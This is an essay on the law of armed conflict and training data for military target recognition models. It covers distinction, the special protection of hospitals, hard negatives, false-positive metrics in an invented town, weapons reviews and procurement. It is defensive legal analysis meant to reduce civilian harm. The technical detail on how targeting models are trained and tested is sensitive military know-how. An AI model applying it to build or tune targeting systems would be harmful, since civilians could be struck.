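# Hard negative data and the principle of distinction in machine target recognition

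## What the law protects and what a recognition model learns

Machine target recognition is the use of trained models to pick out possible military targets in photographs, video, radar images or other sensor data. A model learns this task from examples that people have sorted into categories, and the objects it later marks depend heavily on the examples they chose. Armed forces use some of these models in decision-support systems, which recommend targets or inform targeting while people decide on the attack. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, gives the example of Project Maven, a United States programme that detects, classifies and tracks objects in video. Armed forces use other models in autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

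In either setting the model may mark a hospital, a school or a home as a target. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, forbids attacks on such buildings except under narrow conditions. Before adopting a new weapon, most states have a treaty duty to conduct a weapons review, which checks whether using the weapon would break those rules. The reviewer has to judge, among other things, the training data and in particular its hard negatives, which are examples of civilian objects that resemble military ones closely enough for a model to confuse the two. This requires some understanding of both the classification in the treaties and the one a model learns, because the two don't match well.

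### The general rule and its two conditions

The basic rule, known as the principle of distinction, is in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish between civilian objects and military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.

Under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its total or partial destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". According to *When loss of protection does not permit attack* (Jourdan, 2026), this definition reflects customary law, so it applies beyond the states that have joined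 the Protocol.

Each adjective narrows the definition. Jourdan reads an "effective" contribution as one that is real and discernible. A fortress converted into a museum still has its walls but no longer makes such a contribution. A "definite" advantage cannot be vague or merely potential, and a purely political or economic gain is not a military one. An object can also meet one condition without meeting the other. Jourdan imagines a medical post far from the fighting where an armed group has hidden outdated communications equipment that plays no part in any current or planned operation. Hiding the equipment there may well be a misuse of the post, but destroying the post would bring no military advantage, so it is not a military objective.

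The treaty has no matching description of a civilian object. Article 52(1) defines civilian objects as all objects that are not military objectives. Sassòli and Cameron, two scholars of humanitarian law, think this was unavoidable because no positive definition of a civilian object is possible. They also see an advantage in it, because it underlines that attackers must leave the overwhelming majority of things alone. A recognition model has a superficially similar structure, with a target category and everything else, but its "everything else" consists only of the examples somebody collected. If those include no clinics, the model has not been trained on them, whereas the law's category covers even a building that no one has thought about.

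Article 52(3) also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that an object ordinarily used by civilians, such as a home, school or place of worship, is not contributing effectively to military action. States differ on how much doubt bars an attack. A model has no such presumption unless its designers build in an equivalent.

### Military by nature, or by something else

The words "nature, location, purpose or use" matter for anyone working with images. An object that is military by nature has inherent attributes that contribute to military action. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives military aircraft, enemy missiles and mobile rocket launchers as examples. Such objects tend to look like what they are, although decoys, camouflage and wrecks make appearance a less reliable guide.

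Objects that look ordinary can qualify by the other three routes, which are use, purpose and location. Use means an object's present function, regardless of why it was built. Purpose means how the enemy intends to use it. Location covers places whose position has military value, such as mountain passes, high ground and major access routes. An object that qualifies by one of these routes can also stop qualifying without any visible change. Sari cites the British military manual's example of an enemy headquarters, which stops being a military objective once the formation deploys elsewhere. If the headquarters was in a rented office block, aerial photographs from the week before and the week after might be indistinguishable, even though the label "military objective" would be correct only for the first.

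Transport, communication and energy facilities can serve soldiers and civilians at once. The Asser Institute's *Attacks against prohibited targets* explains that the classification of these dual-use objects depends on the specific facts at the time of the attack. Two identical power stations may therefore have different legal statuses on the same day.

Images can still be useful evidence. A photograph may show a gun on a roof, and a series of photographs may show ammunition lorries coming and going. But inferring a building's use from images usually requires other facts, such as who occupies it, what they are doing there and whether they have left. Legal status is a conclusion from all of those facts together, not a visual category like "has a flat roof" or "is longer than forty metres". Vestner writes from the lawyer's side that much of targeting law is open-textured and leaves commanders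 a margin of judgement, while software needs precise parameters, so somebody has to turn qualitative judgements into quantitative ones. With a trained model, people do much of that conversion when they decide what to put in each category.

### The second protection that hospitals have

The gap between appearance and status is clearest for hospitals, because the law gives them special protection in addition to the general protection of civilian objects. Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits attacks on civilian hospitals in all circumstances and requires all parties to respect and protect them.

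Under Article 19 of the same Convention, a hospital loses this protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, the opposing party must first give due warning, with a reasonable time limit in all appropriate cases, and the warning must go unheeded. Treating wounded soldiers does not count as a harmful act, and neither does keeping small arms that staff have taken from those soldiers and not yet handed over.

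The treaties do not define "acts harmful to the enemy". In *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals*, Rao and Breitegger (2025), legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), give examples from state practice: firing at the enemy for reasons other than self-defence, sheltering able-bodied combatants, storing ammunition, and running a military observation post. They also list things that look military but do not end the protection, including sentries at a medical facility and staff who carry light weapons to defend themselves or their patients. An attacker may omit the warning required before attacks affecting civilians if circumstances do not permit one, but Rao and Breitegger stress that military necessity cannot excuse failing to warn a hospital. If the harmful acts stop, the attacker may not take any military action against the hospital.

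Losing special protection still does not make the hospital a lawful target. Jourdan argues that the two protections apply cumulatively, so an attacker must show that both the Article 19 conditions and the two conditions in Article 52(2) are met. In its commentary on the First Geneva Convention, the ICRC doubted that the difference often matters, because it found it hard to conceive of a harmful act that would not also turn the facility into a military objective. Jourdan suggests some possible examples. A hospital that requires staff to hand out recruitment leaflets helps one side's war effort, but too indirectly to count as an effective contribution to military action. The hidden, obsolete radio equipment is another example.

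Jourdan also considers the four ways an object can gain military status (nature, location, purpose and use) and finds that only use can make a hospital liable to attack. Nature does not apply because a hospital has no inherent military attributes, and location does not apply because standing on strategically important ground is not in itself a harmful act. Purpose, meaning intended future use, does not apply because the required warning is meant to give people the chance to stop what they are doing, and nobody can stop a use that has not begun. If this is right, no hospital is ever a target because of what kind of building it is, and a single picture of the building cannot establish that it is a target, since a picture does not record whether anyone gave a warning or how long they waited.

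Even fairly detailed information may not be enough to justify an attack. In another of Jourdan's examples, an attacker confirms that the basement of a working hospital contains communications equipment, and knows that the same enemy ran front-line operations from underground sites in an earlier war. But medical facilities often have such equipment too. Without evidence of current military use, the advantage of destroying the basement remains speculative.

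Red cross and red crescent emblems are of limited help in identifying hospitals. The Convention calls for parties to make hospital emblems clearly visible to land, air and naval forces, but only so far as military considerations permit. Medical units keep their protection whether or not they display the emblem, as the ICRC notes in *Objects specially protected IHL* (2017); the emblem only makes them easier to identify. A roof without an emblem is therefore weak evidence that a building is not a hospital, and no evidence that an attack on it would be lawful.

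### The duty to verify

Article 57(2)(a) of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the objective is military, that it is neither civilian nor under special protection, and that no other rule of the Protocol prohibits the attack. If it later becomes apparent that the objective is not military or has special protection, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack. They must also refrain from attacking a military objective if they expect the attack to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, so correctly identifying an objective as military is not enough to make an attack lawful.

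The duty to verify targets is a duty of conduct. It requires what is practicable in the circumstances, and an honest mistake after proper checking need not breach it. Sari shows from the text, the drafting history and several national manuals that it requires attention to the specific object. Establishing that rocket launchers as a class are military objectives does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry. Sari divides verification into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object under the law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one examined in the earlier steps.

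With an autonomous weapon system, some of these steps pass to the machine. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must complete verification before launch. Sari thinks this is impossible when the system itself finds the individual target, because the duty to verify continues until someone or something has identified that target. In Sari's view, the operator decides the legal category in advance, and the system then gathers and assesses information and matches individual objects to that category. Whoever is right about the timing, the features the system relies on limit how accurate the match can be.

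Two Israeli weapons illustrate how much those features can differ. The Harpy, a munition that circles over an area looking for air-defence radars, compares the emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile signatures. Sari observes that the hostile emission it uses to confirm a target is also the feature that defines the target category. The SPICE-250, a guided munition, matches camera images against characteristics it has learned from examples. In Sari's scenario modelled on it, the system relies on learned proxies for the legally relevant features, and its reliability depends on how well those proxies track the legal category. They may track it tolerably well for rocket launchers, but there may be no good proxy for buildings that are military only through use.

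### How a model learns from labelled examples

To train a recognition model, people collect a large set of images and label each one "target" or "not a target". Images labelled "target" are positive examples, and the rest are negative examples. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes the pixels of an image and returns a score, often between 0 and 1. A higher score means the image looks more like the positive examples.

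At first the scores are close to random. The training program compares each score with the label and computes a penalty for the difference. In one common scheme, the penalty is −ln(*s*) for a positive example with score *s* and −ln(1 − *s*) for a negative example. If the image shows a school, correctly labelled as a negative, a score of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 0.01, while a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The program then shifts the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over the whole set many times.

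The program treats each label as correct, without checking it against the law, and rewards any pattern in the pixels that predicts the label, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with military use. If the positives in a training set are barracks and the negatives are fields, car parks and detached houses, "long blocks around a fenced yard with vehicles in rows" would separate the two groups almost perfectly, and nothing in training would push the model to learn anything finer. Many hospitals also fit that description. If the set includes such hospitals labelled as negatives, relying on the crude pattern produces errors, and training pushes the model towards features that distinguish hospitals from barracks, if the images contain any. Negatives that a model can easily mistake for positives, like these hospitals, are called hard negatives. Developers often find them through hard-negative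 mining, which means running a model on data without targets and collecting its false alarms.

After training, the developers or users choose a threshold, and the model marks any object that scores above it as a target. A higher threshold produces fewer marks, both correct and incorrect. The score measures how closely an object resembles the examples that people labelled as targets, though it may look like the probability that the object is a military objective.

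Real systems often divide recognition into stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys recognition in synthetic aperture radar images, which sensors can collect in nearly all weather and without daylight. The classical design, which Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993, has three stages. A quick screening discards regions that obviously hold no target, a discrimination stage separates real targets from false alarms caused by natural clutter, and a classification stage assigns the remaining objects to types. The word "clutter" suits rocks and trees, but not the occupied buildings that will cause many of the false alarms in a town. An engineer can count false alarms without distinguishing a hospital building from a rock outcrop.

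### Counting the errors in an invented town

A false positive is a non-target that the model marks as a target. Different ways of counting false positives can give very different impressions of the same model. The example below uses a town of 10,000 buildings, and the town and all its figures are invented. For simplicity, suppose that each building's legal status on the day in question is known, that exactly 100 buildings are military objectives, and that no hospital has lost its protection.

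| Kind of building | Number in the town | Share the model marks | Buildings marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Hospitals | 40 | 15% | 6 |
| Other civilian | 9,860 | 1% | about 99 |
| All | 10,000 | about 2% | about 200 |

The model finds 95 of the 100 military buildings, so its recall, the share of targets it finds, is 95%. Zhou and colleagues want a system to balance recall against precision, the share of marked objects that are targets. Precision here is 95 out of about 200, or roughly 48%. Someone who attacked every marked building would hit more civilian buildings than military ones.

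The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the model marks. The model marks about 105 of the town's 9,900 non-targets, so its rate is about 1.1%. The rate for one kind of protected object is called a group false positive rate. For hospitals it is 15%, which makes a hospital fifteen times as likely to be marked as any other civilian building. The overall rate barely reflects this because there are so few hospitals.

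How can a false positive rate of 1.1% go with a precision below one half? The answer lies in the base rate, the share of all objects in the area that really are targets, which in this town is 1%. A small fraction of a very large number of civilian buildings comes to about as many marks as nearly all of a small number of military ones. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

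precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Precision therefore depends on both the model and the place where it is used. In a garrison town with 1,000 military buildings, 40 hospitals as before and 8,960 other civilian buildings, the same model marks about 1,046 buildings, of which 950 are military. Precision rises to about 91%, although the model is no better. Suppose instead that most of the units leave the original town, so that 10 buildings remain military and 90 return to ordinary civilian use. If the model marks those 90 no more often than other civilian buildings, it will mark about 115 buildings, only 9 or 10 of them military, and precision will be about 8%. If the vacated buildings look just as they did before, the model will probably still mark most of them, and precision will be lower still.

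## Deciding whether the training data falls under a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty rule on weapons reviews, does not mention data. A reviewer who asks a contractor for labelled training photographs therefore needs to argue that the review covers them. The argument is fairly strong for a model built into a weapon and more contested for one that only recommends targets. In both cases it depends on how the armed forces expect to use the model.

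### What Article 36 requires, and of whom

Article 36 applies to any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international rule that binds the state, would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review therefore includes human rights law and environmental law as well as humanitarian law.

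The four stages cover the whole period before a weapon enters service. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reads "study" broadly to include research that a state pays a company or university to do, and a state's examination of a weapon it may buy. If a state is developing surveillance software for its police, the duty begins once the state determines that the software has a military application. A review at the study stage can be fairly light, development usually calls for a more intensive one, and a review at adoption can be shorter if an earlier one found the weapon lawful. The early stages probably matter most for training data, because adding images of clinics and schools is easier while a team is still collecting data than after the model is finished, when the team must retrain it and repeat the tests.

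More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but far fewer seem to perform the duty. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews. The number may have risen since, and the count may have missed some states because they tend to keep their reviews secret, but many parties are probably in breach. The duty isn't especially burdensome in form, since Article 36 doesn't require a standing committee and a single official may carry out the review. Even a commander with a legal adviser may do it, though Buchan doubts that this would work for complex AI, because a commander in the field can't easily consult the engineers.

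The United States and Israel are the only states outside the Protocol known to review their weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel has called legal reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but it has not described them as a customary duty either.

The ICRC instead derives a general duty to review weapons from Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. Buchan accepts this only in part, reading common Article 1 as obliging a state to review a weapon before fielding it, and only against humanitarian law. It imposes no duty during study or development. On this reading, a non-party could lawfully leave the training data unexamined until the model was finished.

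### Why a legal review extends to the data

Reviewers do not have to be engineers, but Buchan argues that they must understand a weapon well enough to judge it, including how its makers trained it and what the test results mean. Even if tests show that a weapon is very good at telling civilians from combatants, Buchan writes, compliance "may be more luck than judgement" without a sound technical explanation for the results. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network (the kind of model behind most modern image recognition) behaves as it does. If they trained it on incomplete, synthetic or biased data, it may also behave unpredictably in surroundings unlike those in the data.

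A model can pass a test by luck. Suppose a developer photographs barracks in winter and hospitals in summer, and sets aside a fifth of the photographs for testing. A model that has learned only to detect snow will get a perfect score, but will start marking hospitals as targets at the first snowfall. The dates on the photographs, unlike the score, show that the model could be relying on snow. Finding out whether it does requires testing it on hospitals photographed in snow.

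The dataset is not a weapon, so Article 36 does not require a separate review of it. But it is evidence of how a weapon will behave, and the more a reviewer needs that evidence, the stronger the duty to examine it. The training data add less if independent tests already cover the kinds of building and the conditions the model will encounter. The reviewer then has to examine the test data closely, because someone also chose and labelled those.

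Buchan describes the reviewer as asking first whether Article 36 applies, then whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon, and then whether a general rule does. No treaty specifically bans target recognition models, so the training data matter mostly for the general rules, above all distinction.

Article 36 calls for a legal assessment and does not require a technical review of a weapon's efficiency, or an ethical or economic one. This limit narrows the questions a reviewer should ask about the training data, but the questions about protected objects remain. It is one of three features of Article 36 that someone could cite to keep the data out of the review, since error rates may look like a matter for engineers. How often a model confuses two types of tank, or whether it misses a third of the rocket launchers, mostly affects whether it is worth buying, but whether it confuses hospitals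 with barracks affects whether its users can obey the law, even if both figures appear in the same table.

The review covers the normal or expected use of a weapon, not every possible misuse, which helps the reviewer decide which data are relevant. The negative examples for a model that finds warships on the open sea should include hospital ships but need not include schools. If an army expects to use a model over towns, the lack of schools in its dataset is a serious defect. The reviewer therefore needs a written statement of the expected use, including the sensor, region, seasons and targets, before judging whether the data are adequate. A statement such as "all environments" sets a standard that very few datasets could meet.

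The hardest of the three objections is that distinction depends on context. Buchan compares a soldier who fires blindly into a wood after hearing a rustle with one who does so in enemy territory, after intelligence reports of an attack planned from that wood. The first attack is probably indiscriminate and the second probably isn't. Commanders usually make such judgements because they know the circumstances, so good data cannot guarantee lawful attacks. But reviewers must consider whether a weapon makes it harder for commanders to comply with the principle of distinction, and may attach conditions to its approval if it does. A model that marks 15% of hospitals as targets, like the one in the invented town, plainly makes it harder to comply.

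Seeing the training data does not always settle the matter either. Buchan notes that some systems keep learning in service, and that an adversary could alter a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military vehicle. Buchan thinks it is up to the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the system severely or refuse it. On this view, missing evidence about training counts against approval, which is useful to a reviewer who has been shown very little.

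### Models that only recommend targets

Few would deny that the review covers a recognition model built into a munition. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for instance, have said that a state reviewing a missile system must consider a targeting sensor that it acquires and installs as part of that system. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain leads from identifying an incoming projectile to engaging it.

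A decision-support system may run on a server far from any weapon and produce a list that analysts read. Whether Article 36 covers it depends mainly on whether it is a "means of warfare", a term the Protocol does not define. States that review only weapons and weapon systems, as the United States does, have some basis for arguing that it falls outside their reviews. A 1979 United States Army regulation defined a weapon system as the weapon and those necessary components that have a direct injuring or damaging effect, and a recognition model has no such effect by itself.

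Buchan adopts a wider definition, under which a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has a "direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Israel has used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to suggest people and buildings as targets in Gaza. Buchan counts both as means of warfare under this definition, even though people make the final decisions. Software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate does not qualify.

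Much depends on what "direct" means here, because two sets of analysts and a pilot may stand between the model's mark and the bomb. If it meant "with no human decision in between", no decision-support system would be a means of warfare, and neither would a radar whose operator reads the screen before anybody fires. Buchan also relies on a more usable test from the researchers Boulanin and Verbruggen, who ask whether a surveillance system collects and processes information used in targeting. This test is broad, and the answer can change without any change to the software. A model that maps buildings for relief work would become a means of warfare once staff began choosing targets from its map, and the lawyers might not hear about it. Klonowska, another scholar of weapons reviews, reaches a similar result by arguing that such systems are at least methods of warfare, meaning ways of using weapons.

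Recent diplomacy may widen the scope further. On 4 September 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a report that characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari explains the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station and the battery are not functionally integrated. The looser new wording covers any combination that can identify, select and engage targets. Read literally, it might make an analytical model part of a weapon system merely because its output may feed one, and Article 36 might then require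 a review of the model. Sari doesn't think it is clear that states intended this.

The case for review seems much stronger than the case against it when a model only outputs marks meaning "possible target". It would be odd to review a missile's sensor for its ability to recognise a launcher but exempt the software that determined where the missile was sent. A state that disagrees must still verify each target before attacking it, and its officers can hardly judge how much checking a mark needs if they don't know how often the model marks hospitals.

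### Whether retraining makes a model new

Developers usually add images to a recognition model's training data, correct labels and train the model again. The new version may keep the old name and program code even though nearly all of its parameters have changed. Article 36 covers only "new" weapons, means and methods of warfare, so a state has to decide whether the retrained model counts as new.

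In Buchan's view, an existing weapon becomes new when it undergoes a material change, which must be judged case by case. Modifying software that passively defends a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into theirs is a material change and needs a review, but making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel is not. Buchan rejects the idea, which he attributes to some states and scholars, including Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, that states must review AI-enabled weapons continuously throughout their lives. Australia's 2024 guide to weapons reviews takes this lifecycle approach to autonomous weapons, extending review from a system's inception through acquisition and into service. Britain's 2016 position is that any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews is similarly broad, treating a weapon as new if it is modified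 after passing a review.

The software and drone examples are easy because a description of the change is enough to classify it. Retraining is different. Take the invented town again, with its 100 military buildings and 40 hospitals, and suppose the developer retrains the model on a larger dataset:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Military buildings marked | 95 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
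| Hospitals marked | 6 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Other civilian buildings marked | about 99 of 9,860 | about 99 of 9,860 |
| Overall false positive rate | about 1.1% | about 1.1% |

The model now marks a quarter of the hospitals as military, even though its headline figures improved slightly. It finds two more military buildings, and its overall false positive rate is the same to one decimal place. The change in how it classifies hospitals is surely material to distinction, and the description "we added more images" would not have revealed it.

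So a state cannot apply the material-change test to a retrained model without first measuring the model's errors on each important kind of protected object. If it does this after every retraining, it is already doing much of what the lifecycle approach requires, so the two positions are closer in practice than they look. They still differ over whether each retraining requires a new legal determination. Buchan's position has a practical advantage here, because under the lifecycle approach a supplier that retrains weekly would generate about fifty determinations a year, and reviewers might well start signing them unread. The lifecycle approach looks better suited to a system that keeps learning in service, because nobody decides on any particular day to change it.

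An army may also use the model, unchanged, in another country. The British formula covers this because the use has changed. A test based on changes to the weapon covers it less clearly, though the original determination would have concerned only the use expected at the time.

States argued over the same threshold at the experts' session of 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, shows that several were unhappy with a draft that called for review of changes with a "substantial" impact. The United Kingdom proposed "material", arguing that lawyers who conduct reviews know that standard better. Ukraine wanted to keep the provision on modified systems separate from the one on new systems, and called it an important safeguard against misuse. None of the proposed adjectives specifies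 how large a rise in the hospital error rate would require a review.

### Models and data that a contractor holds

A state that buys a finished model must review it at the acquisition stage. There is much less disagreement about whether it may rely on the seller's own review. The ICRC guide, which Buchan quotes, states that the purchasing state must conduct its own review and cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's position or another state's evaluation. The United Kingdom conducts a review even when another state has already reviewed the equipment and its armed forces use it.

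A buyer needs to reach its own conclusion about a weapon, partly because sellers have an interest in making strong claims about accuracy. The buyer may also intend to combine the weapon with equipment or methods that the seller never considered. If the weapon uses a trained model, the seller's examples may come from the wrong place. A model that rarely marks hospitals as targets in the seller's test may have been tested only on large modern ones with helipads, while the buyer may expect to use it where many clinics occupy converted houses. The buyer may still treat the seller's test results as evidence, provided it knows what the tests contained.

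Article 36 binds states and gives a reviewer no power to demand files from a company, so access to them depends largely on the contract. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) call the contracting stage a critical opportunity because it determines what a supplier must deliver and prove, including its claims about test results. They argue that, before it invites tenders, a military should write requirements that it can test and put into a contract, instead of trying to add them later. They also recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation requirements and testing protocols.

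For training data, this advice suggests agreeing on the form of access before the buyer pays anything. With a full copy of the dataset, the reviewer's technical staff can count the clinics and recheck the labels. Inspection at the contractor's premises may be nearly as good if they can search freely and not just see samples that the contractor picked. A contractor that refuses both might let the buyer test the model on the buyer's own photographs. This measures the errors on those photographs, but it would miss the snow problem unless the buyer had thought to include snow. If the contractor provides only written documentation, the reviewer has to rely on the contractor's account. Whichever form the parties choose, the contract should probably also cover later retraining and any subcontractor that supplied images or labels, since the main contractor may not hold those records.

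Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge obstacles including commercial sensitivities, the opacity of some AI, its iterative development, and a shortage of the technical literacy needed to assess suppliers' claims. They argue that states' legal obligations and policy commitments require them to keep an independent capacity to test those claims. Without that capacity, a right of access to the training images would be of little use, because the buyer would lack the expertise to assess them.

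How a military acquires a model also matters. It may buy the model as part of a new platform, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software for several systems. An upgrade contract might easily contain no clause on data, particularly if the officials who wrote it thought of the upgrade as maintenance.

Many governments are also trying to speed up procurement. Goussac and Boulanin cite a January 2026 memorandum in which the US Secretary of War directed the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. They warn that states which streamline procurement may cut the steps that give effect to their legal obligations. But they see an opportunity in iterative procurement, where the buyer receives successive versions, if somebody is accountable at each decision point. Each new version could then come with an updated inventory of the training data. They write that it remains "difficult to establish"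 how states are implementing their commitments on responsible AI within these faster procedures, so it would be unwise to assume that reviewers commonly see the data.

### Data and testing in the UN talks

The talks under the CCW might eventually give reviewers a firmer basis for asking about training data. The *Rolling text* of December 2025, the provisional draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), provided that states should conduct legal reviews, test systems in ways that include realistic simulations of their operational use, and take measures against unintended bias, "including bias in data sets". It set no error rate and did not specify what a dataset should contain. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants in consultations on the text in January 2026 urged a stronger link between algorithmic bias and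 the principle of distinction. This link would help reviewers because "bias" by itself could mean almost any imbalance in the data, whereas a tendency to mistake hospitals for barracks bears directly on the law.

States disagreed about testing at the session that ended in September. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the text to call for realistic simulations, and Ukraine argued that these must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary", since other means might establish how a system performs. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had cautioned in March that realistic simulations can indicate how a system will behave only if it is one of the simpler, deterministic ones. A similar caution applies to recognition models. A model that has stopped learning is usually deterministic, giving the same image the same score every time, but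 nobody can simulate every image it will process.

A dispute over the word "traceable" bore more directly on the training data. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep a requirement of traceability, along with predictability, reliability and explainability. The British delegate pointed out that in technical usage the term means being able to reconstruct a system's lifecycle, decision logic and "data lineage", the record of where the data came from and what people did to them. The United Kingdom didn't object to the idea, but thought the text would be clearer if it referred only to explainability. A reviewer might prefer the longer wording, because someone can explain a model's output to an officer reasonably well without any record of who labelled the photographs. In a separate United Nations transcript, another delegation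 late in the session still listed traceability among the parts of the text it supported, along with the provisions on bias and on reviewing modified systems.

Shortly before the group adopted its report, the Turkish delegate said that each state would conduct legal reviews in accordance with its own obligations, and that nothing in the report required anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training datasets, according to the United Nations transcript. This was one state's understanding and not part of the agreed text. It also does not prevent a government from requiring access to data in its own contracts.

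The CCW's review conference in November 2026 did not open treaty negotiations based on the report. The convention works by consensus, and opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a negotiating mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterward whether to make it binding. Until then, a reviewer who wants to see training data has to rely on Article 36 or national policy, and on the terms of the contract.

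## Checking which protected objects the dataset contains and how they are classed

Reviewers with access to the data can begin by listing the protected objects that the system is likely to encounter where the armed forces expect to use it, and counting the examples of each in the dataset. A dataset can fail this check before anyone computes an error rate. If it contains no clinics, for example, testing the model on it can't show how the model treats them. Reviewers also need to know how the dataset classes these objects, because the model can output only the categories it has learned. Labellers may have labelled a hospital in a photograph as "hospital" or left it unmarked.

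### Listing the expected objects and counting them

The list of protected objects should be based on what exists in the place where the system will be used, because the dataset's category names will omit whatever its makers overlooked. For a town, the list would normally include hospitals, improvised clinics, schools, places of worship, ambulances and shelters for displaced people. Health ministries, aid organisations and the armed forces' own no-strike lists can supply much of it. Improvised clinics are the hardest to list. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, point out that medical facilities may be in tents or in buildings meant for something else. They also cite a recommendation by the UN Secretary-General that parties record where medical facilities are and update the record regularly. Updates matter because a list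 made before the war would miss most of the clinics that opened because of it.

The count then needs to separate regions, seasons, sensors and states of damage, since each can change how a building appears in an image. A red cross on a roof may be obvious in an ordinary photograph, but Devitt and colleagues note that a coloured marking won't necessarily stand out in infrared. A hospital with a collapsed wing and no cars outside may look more like an abandoned barracks than an intact hospital.

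The table below gives invented figures for a model that an army expects to use in one region, in every season, with ordinary and infrared cameras. The last three columns count only objects in that region.

| Kind of object | All regions | Region of use | In snow | In infrared | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 600 | 40 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Improvised clinics | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Schools | 1,400 | 150 | 60 | 10 | 8 |
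| Places of worship | 900 | 80 | 30 | 4 | 5 |
| Ambulances | 250 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Shelters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The supplier could truthfully advertise 600 hospitals, yet the dataset has no infrared images of hospitals in the region and no shelters at all. Working out how many examples a test needs takes statistics, but a test with no examples of these cases cannot measure how well a system recognizes them.

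No dataset will fill every combination. Five regions, four seasons, three sensors and two states of damage make 120 combinations, so 600 hospitals would give only five for each, even if the collectors had spread them evenly. If the statement of expected use names one region and one sensor, only eight combinations remain, and it is much more reasonable to ask a supplier to fill those. The count should also be of separate objects rather than images, because forty photographs of one hospital may help a model cope with changing light but still show only one hospital.

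### Objects taken for threats and objects not seen

SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* describes two ways a biased model can harm civilians. It can misidentify civilians or civilian objects as lawful targets, or it can fail to detect protected people or objects in the target area. SIPRI defines bias fairly narrowly, as an unintended, systemic and unfair inclination towards or against certain people, but errors with other causes can do harm in the same two ways.

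SIPRI's examples show how harm could occur, but not how often it does. They come partly from a 2025 workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical systems. One case involved loitering munitions that search for weapons stores and temporary command centres by shape, layout, architectural style and building material. If the developers ignored regional variation, an ordinary local building might match the target description. The participants thought the danger was greater for command centres, which are military only because of how they are used. To identify them, a system may also rely on how people move around a building, and it could mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity. As an example of failure to identify, SIPRI describes a system that uses phone activity as a sign of civilian presence and so misses people without phones. In a separate article on the same research, Bruun and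 Bo describe a system that overlooks people in wheelchairs because its training data included too few of them.

Mistaking a protected object for a target mainly risks violating distinction and the duty to verify targets, while failing to identify a protected object mainly risks violating proportionality, because a commander can't weigh harm to people nobody has noticed. For example, a model may correctly mark a barracks but fail to identify the house next door as a clinic. It has made no false positive, but an officer who relies on it may choose a bomb large enough to destroy both buildings.

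A low false positive rate is only part of what a reviewer needs. SIPRI sees weapons reviews as a good time to check whether a dataset represents the intended environment. But it notes that many military systems build on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained by private companies, so the supplier may be unable to list all the images used to train its product. A reviewer can still count the protected objects in the data the supplier added and in the test data.

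### Hospitals as background or as a separate class

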